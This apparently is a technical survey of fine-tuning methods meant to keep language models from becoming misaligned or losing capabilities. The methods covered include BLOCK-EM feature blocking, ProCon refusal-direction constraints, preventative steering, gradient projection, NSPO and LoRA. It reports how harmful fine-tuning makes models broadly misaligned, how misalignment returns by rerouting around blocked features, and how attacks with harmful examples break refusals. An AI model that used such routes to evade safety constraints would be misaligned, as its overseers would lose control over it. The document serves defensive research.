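A penalty on a fixed direction works only as long as that direction still represents the same feature. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, found that the arrangement of personality directions is highly stable between aligned models and their harmful fine-tunes. Vectors extracted from the original model could still regulate misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Du and colleagues found the opposite for refusal. They recomputed the refusal direction during training and measured its cosine similarity with the original. The direction drifted steadily in all three models they tested, most sharply in the first pass over the data and strongly in the layers near the output.

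These findings are compatible. Aneja and colleagues measured how personality directions lie relative to one another, which would not change if they all rotated together. The refusal direction is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it will move once a model starts to treat harmful requests like any others. Its drift may therefore be a result of lost refusals as much as a cause. It is also not settled whether personality directions are stable. Costa and Vicente argue that the representations that distinguish one persona from another deteriorate in emergent misalignment, and found that a model's repeated answers in the same role became less consistent.

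A direction's name is also a poor guide to what constraining it will do. Misalignment rose above 40% when Aneja and colleagues removed the "evil" direction and fell below 3% when they amplified it. OpenAI's toxic persona feature had the opposite effect. Anyone choosing features to hold in place therefore has to test them by steering, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did.

### How BLOCK-EM selects and blocks features

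BLOCK-EM needs a safe model and a misaligned version of it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned a copy on bad financial advice. They used an existing sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features for the model's layer 20 of 32, and chose features in three steps.

1. They ran both models on the same 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues had used. They kept the 250 features whose average activation had risen most in the misaligned model and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
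2. They steered the safe model along each feature in the direction that the harmful training had taken, and the misaligned model in the opposite direction. They kept about 80 features that made the first model worse and the second one better.
3. For each of these, they looked for the greatest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They ranked the features by their effect at that strength and kept 20.

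The second step is a coarse screen that steers each model at one fixed strength, because testing every candidate at many strengths would take too much computation. At one answer per prompt, screening 500 features in two models takes 44,000 generated answers. Testing all 500 at the third step's 15 strengths would take 660,000.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the safe model again with a penalty on the 20 features. Let $z_{t,k}$ be the activation of feature $k$ at answer token $t$, $K^+$ the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. The penalty is

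$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Bigl[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max\bigl(0,\, z_{t,k}(\theta) - z_{t,k}(\theta_0)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max\bigl(0,\, z_{t,k}(\theta_0) - z_{t,k}(\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

and the full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$. Suppose a sarcasm feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.2 in the reference model. If training raises it to 0.5, the penalty is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. If training lowers it to 0.1, the penalty is zero. For a feature in $K^-$ the rule is reversed, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 costs 0.04 and a rise costs nothing.

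The weights look very large next to those for KL. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, a harmful shift of only 0.01 in one feature, if it occurs at every answer token, adds 1.3 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy. The 20 features can therefore barely move in the harmful direction. Everything else in the model can change without being penalized, even though the penalty is computed on the harmful training text.

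### What blocking achieved

Plain training on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the rate was 21%, with hardly any incoherence. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$ it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Much of that incoherence comes from the layers above the blocked one, which still adapt to the training data because the penalty can't affect them. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its level under plain training.

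The features also transfer between subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the 20 features from financial advice while training on six domains. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average, the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and in-domain performance (here, the model's success rate at giving the bad advice it was trained to give) fell by 4.14% in relative terms. A larger set of 42 features did at least as well, although the paper puts the reduction in misalignment at 95% in one place and about 97% in others. The researchers obtained similar results when they repeated the whole procedure on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen2.5-7B.

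Several controls show that the choice of features matters:

- Blocking 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment.
- Blocking the 20 features with the largest change in activation, without the steering tests, reduced it only partly.
- Randomly swapping features between $K^+$ and $K^-$ weakened the effect, as did blocking only one of the two groups. This fits OpenAI's finding that misalignment both strengthens harmful features and weakens protective ones.
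- Misalignment fell as the set grew from one feature to 20, with a steep drop at about 13. The three features added just before the drop did little alone.

The last of these results limits the premise, because blocking a single feature doesn't prevent misalignment, even though a single feature can steer a model into it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also selected and blocked features at the final layer, where the effect was much weaker. This could be a reason to constrain a model well before its output, but the final layer's autoencoder came from the pretrained model rather than the chat model, so its features may have fitted the chat model less well.

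Averaged over the six domains and at similar in-domain performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than a KL penalty, preventative steering, inoculation prompting or steering after training. The KL result calls for caution because the baseline, taken from Kaczér and colleagues, computes KL on the harmful training text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report no comparison with KL on separate anchor data, which had worked better for Soligo and Turner.

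### How misalignment came back

The results above come from one pass over 5,900 examples. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty weights. A model trained for two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$ gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. The blocking loss stayed near zero throughout, so the model had become misaligned without the 20 features returning.

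Misalignment could have returned in three ways. The features might have changed their meaning, other directions at layer 20 or below might have taken over their role, or the later layers might have learned to produce misalignment from harmless-looking activations. To test the last explanation, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer above 20 and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned, so changes in the later layers were not necessary.

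They also used activation patching, which replaces one model's activations with another's without changing the weights. As the misaligned model wrote each token, they replaced that token's vector at layer 20 with the original model's. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, even though the layers above kept their fine-tuned weights. The harmful signal must therefore already be present by layer 20.

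Patching can't show whether old features had changed meaning or new ones had taken over, because it replaces the whole vector. Ustaomeroglu and Qu point out that the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature plays the same role as before. The frozen-layer test is stronger evidence on this point than they suggest. With layers 21 to 32 fixed, a given vector at layer 20 affects the answer as it did before training, so the return can't be explained by a change in how later layers process the old features.

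A second search for features gave the most direct evidence of rerouting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned and found new features at layer 20 that could still steer misalignment, with about 60% of the first set's average effect. Blocking all 100 old and new features kept misalignment consistently lower during long training.

This failure is unsurprising because layer 20 has 4,096 dimensions, and 20 features can restrict at most 20 of them. A penalty on the whole vector would discourage every alternative route on the training text, but it would also oppose whatever changes the task needs. Penalizing only selected features leaves the model freer to learn but restricts fewer of these routes, a drawback that grows with the length of training. Soligo and Turner had seen narrow models become broadly misaligned after a KL penalty was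 removed, whereas with BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned while the penalty was still in force. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report no equally long run with KL, so it isn't clear whether KL would have prevented misalignment for longer.

### Holding the refusal direction

Du and colleagues call their method ProCon, for projection constraint. They compute the refusal direction $r_\ell$ at each layer from the original model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and scale it to length 1. A vector's projection on that direction is the dot product $r_\ell \cdot h$, a single number. The loss is

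$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \bigl| r_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x;\theta) - r_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x;\theta_0) \bigr|$$

In two dimensions, suppose the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$ and the original vector is $(3, 4)$. If training moves the vector to $(3, 9)$, its projection is still 3, so ProCon adds no penalty, while a full activation penalty adds 25. If training moves it to $(2, 4)$, both add 1. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, ProCon constrains 32 quantities per token instead of 131,072. Unlike BLOCK-EM, it penalises both increases and decreases in the projection, so it also discourages the model from becoming more inclined to refuse, at least on the training text.

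The training data were harmless (6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary instructions), but ten passes over them badly weakened the model's refusals. Du and colleagues tested a constant penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and a warm-up version that starts with a weight of 1 or 2 and then removes the penalty. They also added 1,000 safety examples to some runs. The main comparison method is SWAT, which first trains the parts of the model that can be changed with the least harm to safety. The first number in each cell is the average success rate, in percent, across six kinds of harmful request and jailbreak, and the second is accuracy on reasoning problems.

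| Training method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Plain training | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| SWAT | 27.8 / 66.8 | 31.4 / 76.4 | 55.9 / 75.4 |
| ProCon, constant | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| ProCon, warm-up | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3 / 66.8 | not reported | not reported |
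| SWAT, safety examples | 24.8 / 67.2 | 11.0 / 76.8 | 20.9 / 76.2 |
| ProCon, warm-up, safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

ProCon protected refusals with almost no loss in reasoning, but the constant version barely helped Llama 3. The warm-up version did better in all three models. It is based on the observation that the refusal direction moves most at the start of training, when the loss is high and the updates are large. Its success suggests that a constraint doesn't need to last the whole run when the training data put little steady pressure on refusals. This doesn't conflict with the BLOCK-EM result, because bad advice puts constant pressure on the features that BLOCK-EM holds in place.

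Safety examples account for a large part of the best scores. In Llama 2, they lowered the success rate from 61.2% to 35.3% without any penalty, and adding the warm-up penalty lowered it further to 12.9%. Du and colleagues didn't test safety examples alone in the other two models, so the penalty's separate contribution there is unknown, and SWAT with the same examples came within about three points of ProCon. Safety examples probably help ProCon by extending its anchor data. Without them, that data contains only harmless requests, which all lie towards one end of the refusal direction.

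Deliberate attacks are harder to defend against. With 100 harmful examples in Llama 2's training data, the attack success rate was 67.1% under plain training and 39.8% with the warm-up penalty. Adding the safety examples to the penalty lowered it to 15.2%, compared with 32.0% for SWAT with the same examples. Du and colleagues' baselines don't include a KL penalty, so these results don't show whether holding the refusal direction in place works better than holding outputs in place.

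### Removing the reason to change a feature

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced preventative steering, which works without a penalty. The method adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This vector is the average difference in activations between answers that show a trait and answers that don't. Lambert explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

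As a simplified example, suppose the training data fit best when the activations lie 3 units further along a "sycophancy" vector. Plain training moves the model by 3. If the researchers add 2 units during training, the weights supply only 1, and that shift remains after the vector is removed. Adding 5 would push the weights 2 units the other way, and subtracting 2 would make them supply 5. This effect may explain a puzzling result from Drake and Eberstadt (2026), described in the persona-subspace study. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of equal length lowered it. The experiment used only one seed per condition.

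In practice, preventative steering only partly reduces the unwanted trait, and it also affects other behaviour. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. At the greatest steering strength, sycophancy was still at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. MMLU scores hardly changed, so the method looked harmless on the usual measures.

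Steering also changed how often the models refused. After training on hallucinated answers, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark was 61% to 91% in the three models. At full steering strength it was 4% to 22%, a far larger change than in hallucination itself. This side effect was beneficial, and much of it probably offset damage from the training data. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were small and inconsistent. The success rate of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of XSTest's unsafe prompts instead of 42%. Each figure comes from a single run, but steering with a persona vector evidently affects more than the trait it is named for. The loss of in-domain learning that Kaczér and colleagues found on legal and security advice may have the same cause.

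Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes a direction during training instead of adding one. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 for an unwanted concept, the model computes with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ in place of $h$. A shift along $d$ then has no effect on the loss, so training does not favour one. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) shows that when features are removed matters. A model trained on examples that warned against a behaviour had learned to produce that behaviour 88% of the time. Setting selected features to zero while the model wrote did not change this rate, but further training with the features at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss in coding ability.

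Constraining a direction can hurt the intended task if the task also depends on it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing the persona subspace throughout training on harmful data cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the model's success rate at giving the bad advice it was being trained to give also fell, from 90% to 0%. Giving reckless advice on one subject may be an instance of the general disposition that was removed. BLOCK-EM avoided most of this loss, perhaps because it leaves the features at their original level instead of erasing them.

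Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, make the same criticism of ablation and add that it requires someone to name the unwanted concept first. Their alternative, GRASP, starts with an ordinary LoRA run and takes the strongest direction of each weight update. It then discards that run and trains again, removing the part of every gradient that would rebuild the update along those directions, so the model keeps whatever it already had along them. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all measured misalignment from insecure-code training and retained 98% of the task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth.

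GRASP depends on the harmful persona being the strongest component of the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds because the pretrained model predicts the persona less well than the task, so the persona produces larger gradients. If the task were the strongest component, GRASP would block the task instead. The source of the direction also matters. In the persona-subspace study, removing an activation direction from the weight gradients left misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the intervention. A direction that controls behaviour in the activations may be largely unrelated to the directions in which training changes the weights.

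### What a developer needs in order to select

Developers must know the harm in advance for BLOCK-EM to interfere little with the task. Its search starts with prompts that bring out misalignment and a judge that recognises it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because the behaviour was known and conspicuous and the fine-tuning was brief. Using only activations on the training data, they found the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features among the 100 features whose activations had risen most. But a developer still has to know what harm to look for to test which of those 100 cause it. A penalty on all activations, or on outputs, doesn't require that knowledge.

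The search also needs a model that has already gone wrong. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes comparing a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning. This requirement is fairly easy to meet for emergent misalignment, since one bad run on financial advice supplied features that worked for six domains, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their lists of features. But those lists apply to one model and one autoencoder, so a developer with a new model has to obtain a new autoencoder and repeat the search. ProCon needs only a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, but it protects only refusals.

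The case for holding only a few chosen features in place is strongest when a provider knows which harm it wants to prevent and trains for a short time. When training is long, or the harm is one that no one has yet looked for, the main weakness is that the other features can change freely. A provider could combine a strong penalty on the chosen features with a weak one on the rest of the vector, so that rerouting through other features is also penalized. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest constraining several layers and adjusting the penalty during training, but their longest runs show only that blocking more features slows the return of misalignment.

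## Do orthogonal or low-rank weight updates protect capabilities?

A developer can also restrict the weight update. An orthogonal update leaves out the directions that would damage a protected ability, and a low-rank update lets only a few directions change. Orthogonal updates preserved capabilities well in two studies of safety training, although one summarises its results with a misleading average. Low-rank updates are less dependable. In one study, LoRA kept reasoning models almost intact during safety training, but in another it did more damage than full fine-tuning in most comparisons.

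### Removing part of the gradient

Each training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient of the loss. Let $R$ be a reference loss, measured on ordinary tasks that the model should keep doing well, and $g_R$ its gradient. For a small step $\Delta$,

$$R(\theta + \Delta) \approx R(\theta) + g_R \cdot \Delta$$

so the reference loss stays where it was, to first order, if the step is at right angles to $g_R$. Gradient projection, which Azarbal and colleagues used to protect alignment from a harmful task, ensures this by removing the part of the safety gradient that lies along $g_R$. Here it protects capabilities from safety training. With several reference losses, the method first turns their gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1 and then subtracts the overlap with each. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to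 first order, the projected gradient reduces the safety loss fastest.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both at zero, and a reference loss of $x + y^2/2$, so the reference gradient is $(1, 0)$. The safety gradient is $(-3, 4)$ and the learning rate is 0.1.

- The plain step moves the weights to $(0.3, -0.4)$ and raises the reference loss by $0.3 + 0.08 = 0.38$.
- The projected gradient is $(0, 4)$, so the step goes to $(0, -0.4)$ and raises the reference loss by 0.08.

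Projection removes all of the 0.30 that the first-order formula predicts. The other 0.08 comes from the curvature term $y^2/2$, which a first-order method does not include. Projection also slows safety training. To first order, the plain step lowers the safety loss by 2.5 and the projected step by 1.6.

Recomputing the reference gradient between steps helps limit the rise in reference loss caused by curvature. Suppose the developer takes two steps at a rate of 0.05 instead of one at 0.1. After the first step, the weights are at $(0, -0.2)$ and the reference gradient has changed to $(1, -0.2)$. If the second step uses this new gradient, the reference loss rises by a total of 0.033 instead of 0.08.

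Projection also removes overlap that would have helped. If the safety gradient were $(3, 4)$, the plain step would improve the ordinary tasks too, lowering the reference loss by 0.22. The projected gradient is still $(0, 4)$, and the reference loss still rises by 0.08. A method could keep this benefit by projecting only when the gradients conflict, but Sun and colleagues' method always projects.

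### What safety training costs, and what projection saves

Sun and colleagues call their method orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety data set, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. They tested the method with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The reference losses came from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, so each projection removes two directions from a space of more than seven billion dimensions. Removing them can matter only if the safety gradient lies along them far more than chance would predict.

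Each cell in the table shows the IFEval score, which measures instruction following, and then the StrongReject score, which here measures resistance to two jailbreak methods. Before safety training, the scores were 64.33 / 44.83 for Qwen and 67.28 / 56.59 for Llama.

| Model and training | Full fine-tuning | With OGPSA | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | 57.30 / 90.48 | 63.03 / 87.37 | 51.39 / 95.54 |
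| Qwen, DPO | 63.22 / 63.60 | 63.40 / 72.64 | 61.55 / 68.96 |
| Qwen, supervised then DPO | 51.94 / 95.53 | 63.96 / 97.14 | 29.39 / 100.00 |
| Llama, supervised | 57.12 / 97.27 | 60.26 / 94.81 | 51.20 / 96.62 |
| Llama, DPO | 41.22 / 97.66 | 63.77 / 85.89 | 58.99 / 87.35 |
| Llama, supervised then DPO | 43.25 / 99.87 | 57.67 / 94.48 | 16.82 / 99.93 |

The alignment tax depends heavily on the model, the training method and the benchmark. DPO lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 26 points and Qwen's by only one. MMLU fell by less than five points in all six full fine-tuning runs, so measuring only MMLU would have shown almost no tax.

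OGPSA improved instruction following in every case, though by very little for Qwen with DPO, where there was hardly any loss to prevent. But it usually made the models somewhat less safe. With OGPSA, Llama refused 45.8% of toxic prompts from real users after two-stage training, compared with 59.4% without it.

A developer could make the same kind of trade by training less. Sun and colleagues test this roughly by averaging the weights from before and after safety training. For Qwen with supervised training, averaging scored 61.74 on IFEval and 66.65 on StrongReject, both lower than OGPSA. For Llama with DPO, averaging scored 63.36 on IFEval, nearly the same as OGPSA, but 73.22 on StrongReject, which was much lower. In the other two Llama settings, averaging kept more instruction following but less safety than OGPSA, so neither method was clearly better. Mixing in 10,000 general examples also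 did worse than OGPSA for Qwen with supervised training, scoring 53.42 on IFEval and 70.38 on StrongReject.

OGPSA also adds less training time than mixing in general data. Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes by itself, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general data.

### The average gain

Sun and colleagues report that adding OGPSA to Qwen's supervised training raised their summary measure, "average gain", from 33.91% to 39.06%. Both figures match the published scores if the average gain is the mean, over ten benchmarks, of each score's relative change from the original model. This calculation gives small absolute changes a lot of weight when the original score was low. The most extreme example is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The original Qwen scored 3.33%, plain safety training lowered this to 0.79%, and adding OGPSA raised it to 3.61%.

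In relative terms, that is a fall of 76% against a rise of 8%. SimpleQA alone adds 8.5 points to the average gain, and the other nine benchmarks together subtract 3.3, mainly because OGPSA lost some refusals of toxic prompts. Most of the 33.91% also comes from a single test, because the refusal rate on toxic prompts quadrupled from a low starting point. Sun and colleagues warn readers to interpret the average together with the individual scores, which are the better evidence. Instruction following recovered from 57.30 to 63.03, close to the original 64.33, a benefit that the average hides.

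The change on SimpleQA may reflect the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge. A model trained only on refusals may start to decline ordinary factual questions, and the reference data would then be preventing this. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems, the SimpleQA score was still 3.44%, which suggests that the protected direction isn't specific to facts. Instruction following was 60.63, somewhat lower than with the original reference data. Counting refusals on SimpleQA would test whether refusals explain the change. The other benchmarks can't test this, because Sun and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from XSTest and so did not measure over-refusal.

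A developer can't tell which abilities a reference set will protect just from what it contains. In supervised training, the truthfulness direction alone gave 3.70% on SimpleQA and 62.85 on instruction following, about as good as both directions. The helpfulness direction alone gave 1.16% and 58.04, little better than no projection, even though it came from a set of general instructions and answers, which seems the more natural choice for protecting instruction following.

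### Leaving stored activations unchanged

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect capabilities one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies each input vector by its weight matrix $W$. Before safety training, they run the model on general data and store the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$. If the update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

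$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

and the layer produces the same outputs as before on every stored input. This holds for an update of any size, because the layer is linear.

Suppose the stored inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, so the general data never use the second coordinate. Projection then deletes the first column of any proposed update:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

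The projected update doesn't change the output for $(2, 0)$, whereas the unprojected update would have changed it by $(10, 4)$. For a new input $(1, 1)$, the projected update changes the output by $(3, 1)$. Safety training can therefore still change the outputs for harmful requests if those requests produce activations along directions that are rare in the general data.

NSPO is a hard form of activation anchoring. If every trained layer obeys the constraint and the other weights stay fixed, the first layer's outputs on the stored data don't change, so the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on to the final probabilities. An exact projection therefore prevents changes that an activation penalty would only discourage. Because the final probabilities on the stored data can't change, the constraint is also stricter on that data than any KL penalty.

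In practice the projection is only approximate. Niu and colleagues take 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematical and coding tasks, which contain far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so the inputs probably have some component along every direction. They therefore compute the matrix $KK^\top$, whose eigenvalues measure how large the stored inputs are along each eigenvector, and allow updates only along eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005. For one layer with unchanged inputs, the total squared change in its outputs is then at most $0.0005\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. An optimiser that rescales individual weights after the projection would loosen this limit.

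The researchers trained two chat models with GRPO on about 11,000 safety prompts, with a separate safety classifier providing the reward. Lower is better in the first two rows of the table, and higher is better in the rest.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers (%) | 34.15 → 16.81 | 41.88 → 19.54 |
| HarmBench, harmful answers (%) | 7.50 → 0.18 | 13.83 → 0.50 |
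| MMLU (%) | 63.79 → 63.64 | 71.71 → 71.74 |
| MATH, competition problems (%) | 27.55 → 27.10 | 74.80 → 75.05 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 13.37 → 13.43 | 24.07 → 24.05 |
| AlpacaEval, preferred answers (%) | 96.15 → 93.23 | 94.35 → 94.33 |

Apart from Llama's loss on AlpacaEval, NSPO caused almost no loss of capability. Another safety method in the study, W-DOOR, reduced Qwen's harmful answers on SORRY-Bench further, to 15.00%, but halved its MATH score. None of the fourteen benchmarks tests for over-refusal, so NSPO could still have made the models refuse some harmless requests.

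Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with a KL penalty. GRPO without any constraint made the models safe but damaged their capabilities. Adding the usual KL term preserved the capabilities but severely weakened the safety training, while NSPO made the models safe and preserved their capabilities. Each step was also faster with NSPO than with KL (102 seconds for Qwen, compared with 129) because NSPO doesn't run a reference model.

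The two constraints used different data, so this result doesn't establish that anchoring activations works better than anchoring outputs. GRPO computed its KL penalty on answers to the training prompts, which were safety prompts, so the penalty pulled the model back towards its old, less safe answers. NSPO computed its constraint only on general tasks. A fair comparison would have computed the KL penalty on the same general tasks.

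The size of the stored data set also works like a penalty weight. When Niu and colleagues increased the set from 500 to 2,000 examples, capabilities improved but safety got worse, because a larger set leaves fewer unused directions for safety training.

### Does curvature undo the protection?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that orthogonality gives false reassurance. They study the opposite problem, in which later training on a harmless task erodes safety, but the argument could apply equally to capabilities. It rests on three conditions:

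- Safety depends on a small number of directions in weight space, along which even small movements do a lot of damage.
- The new task's gradient starts out almost at right angles to all of them.
- The task's loss surface curves in such a way that the gradient turns towards them during training.

Over a short training time $t$, the weights move by approximately

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

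where $\theta^*$ is the starting point, $g$ the task gradient there, and $\nabla g$ the matrix that describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Under the second condition, the term in $t$ contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions, but the term in $t^2$ does. The damage grows with the square of the movement, hence with $t^4$. Early in training, doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

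A two-weight example shows how this happens. Let the task loss be $-y - xy$ and the safety loss $x^2/2$. At the origin the task gradient is $(0, -1)$, which has no component along $x$, the sensitive direction. But as $y$ grows, the gradient gains an $x$ component of $-y$, so training also moves $x$. At training time $t = 0.1$, $x$ is about 0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.0000125. At $t = 0.2$, they are about 0.02 and 0.0002.

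This defeats a method that checks the first step and then trains freely, but not one that projects every step, because the projection would delete the $x$ component each time and keep $x$ at zero. The theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't apply directly to OGPSA or NSPO. The more serious problem for them is that the sensitive directions may change during training. Springer and colleagues say that a projection protects only temporarily unless it keeps tracking those directions.

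The ablations of OGPSA show that this problem is real but manageable in short runs. When Sun and colleagues computed the two reference directions only once, Qwen scored 58.04 on instruction following and 1.02% on SimpleQA after supervised training, hardly better than without projection. Updating the directions every 30 steps raised the scores to 63.03 and 3.61%. A run had about 234 steps, so eight sets of directions were enough. Updating every 5 steps gave no further overall benefit in supervised training.

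NSPO preserved capabilities without ever updating its projection. This is probably because it constrains what each layer does to stored inputs, whereas OGPSA relies on a local approximation that becomes inaccurate as the weights change. NSPO's constraint stays valid as long as those inputs stay the same, and it helps keep them the same. The constraint doesn't cover general tasks whose activations differ from the stored ones.

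Springer and colleagues offer little experimental evidence that curvature turns the gradient toward the directions in which safety is most sensitive. Measuring how strongly it does so would have taken too much computation, and their main experiments don't test any projection method. The experiments do show that safety is sensitive mostly to changes in a few directions, and that a score for the overlap between a finished update and those directions largely separates dangerous data sets from safe ones after full fine-tuning. But the score doesn't distinguish overlap that was present in the gradient from the start from overlap that arose because curvature turned the gradient later.

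Their claim that the damage is inevitable also applies only when the three conditions are met. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but raised Llama 3.2 3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama's score was 1.10, no worse than before training.

There is better evidence that avoiding conflict at the start isn't enough. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ranked ordinary instruction examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data. They then fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 examples that resembled them least. The harmful-answer rate rose from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples, so choosing low-conflict data helped but most of the damage remained. The experiment doesn't test projection, because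 the examples with the least conflict can still conflict somewhat, and nothing corrected the gradients during training.

Some methods take curvature into account directly. In the first worked example, such a method would penalise movement in $y$, which the projection ignored. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies this approach to LoRA. It estimates how sharply the loss on the original tasks curves in each direction, and penalises adapter weights more in directions where the loss curves more. This reduced forgetting by about four percentage points compared with plain LoRA, and worked better when the data used for the estimate covered the original tasks more broadly.

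Guo and colleagues instead tested adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose training loss changes little when they are slightly disturbed. With 100 ordinary examples, it lowered the harmful-answer rate of the standard Llama chat model from 75.4% to 63.3%, and with 5,000 from 71.2% to 68.5%. The small benefit isn't very surprising, because the method finds weights where the new task's loss is flat, and safety may still be sensitive to small changes in those weights.

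### What low rank restricts

LoRA limits how many directions can change in each weight matrix, which may reduce how much an update overlaps with what the model has already learned. But training still determines which directions change, so even a rank-1 update can damage a capability if the most useful direction for the new task also matters for that capability.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the standard early study, gives qualified support to the idea that low-rank updates protect capabilities. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics and measured forgetting with three tests of reasoning and common sense. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the model with all its weights updated solved 26.3% of programming problems and averaged 54.5% on the forgetting tests. The model trained with rank-256 LoRA solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%.

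Only part of this advantage comes from learning less. On a set of programming questions and answers, the rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning and forgot less. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Lower ranks learned less and forgot less, so lowering the rank works rather like raising a penalty weight. Full fine-tuning produced updates with ranks 10 to 100 times as high as those of a typical LoRA.

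*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA led to less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. But with large learning rates, LoRA could lead to more forgetting. This matters for safety training because studies have used very different learning rates.

LoRA also slows the loss of refusals during later harmless training. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the standard Llama chat model gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time before training. After 100 ordinary instruction examples, the rate was 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with a rank-32 LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 71.2% and 44.8%. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B were lower, at 57.9% and 9.1%.

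Capabilities followed the same pattern. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score had fallen from 68.6% to 28.0% with full fine-tuning, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but only to 65.3% with LoRA. Such a large drop suggests that the full fine-tuning was too aggressive, so these figures probably exaggerate the benefit of low rank. Guo and colleagues also didn't match the two methods by how well they had learned the new examples.

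### Safety training with low-rank updates

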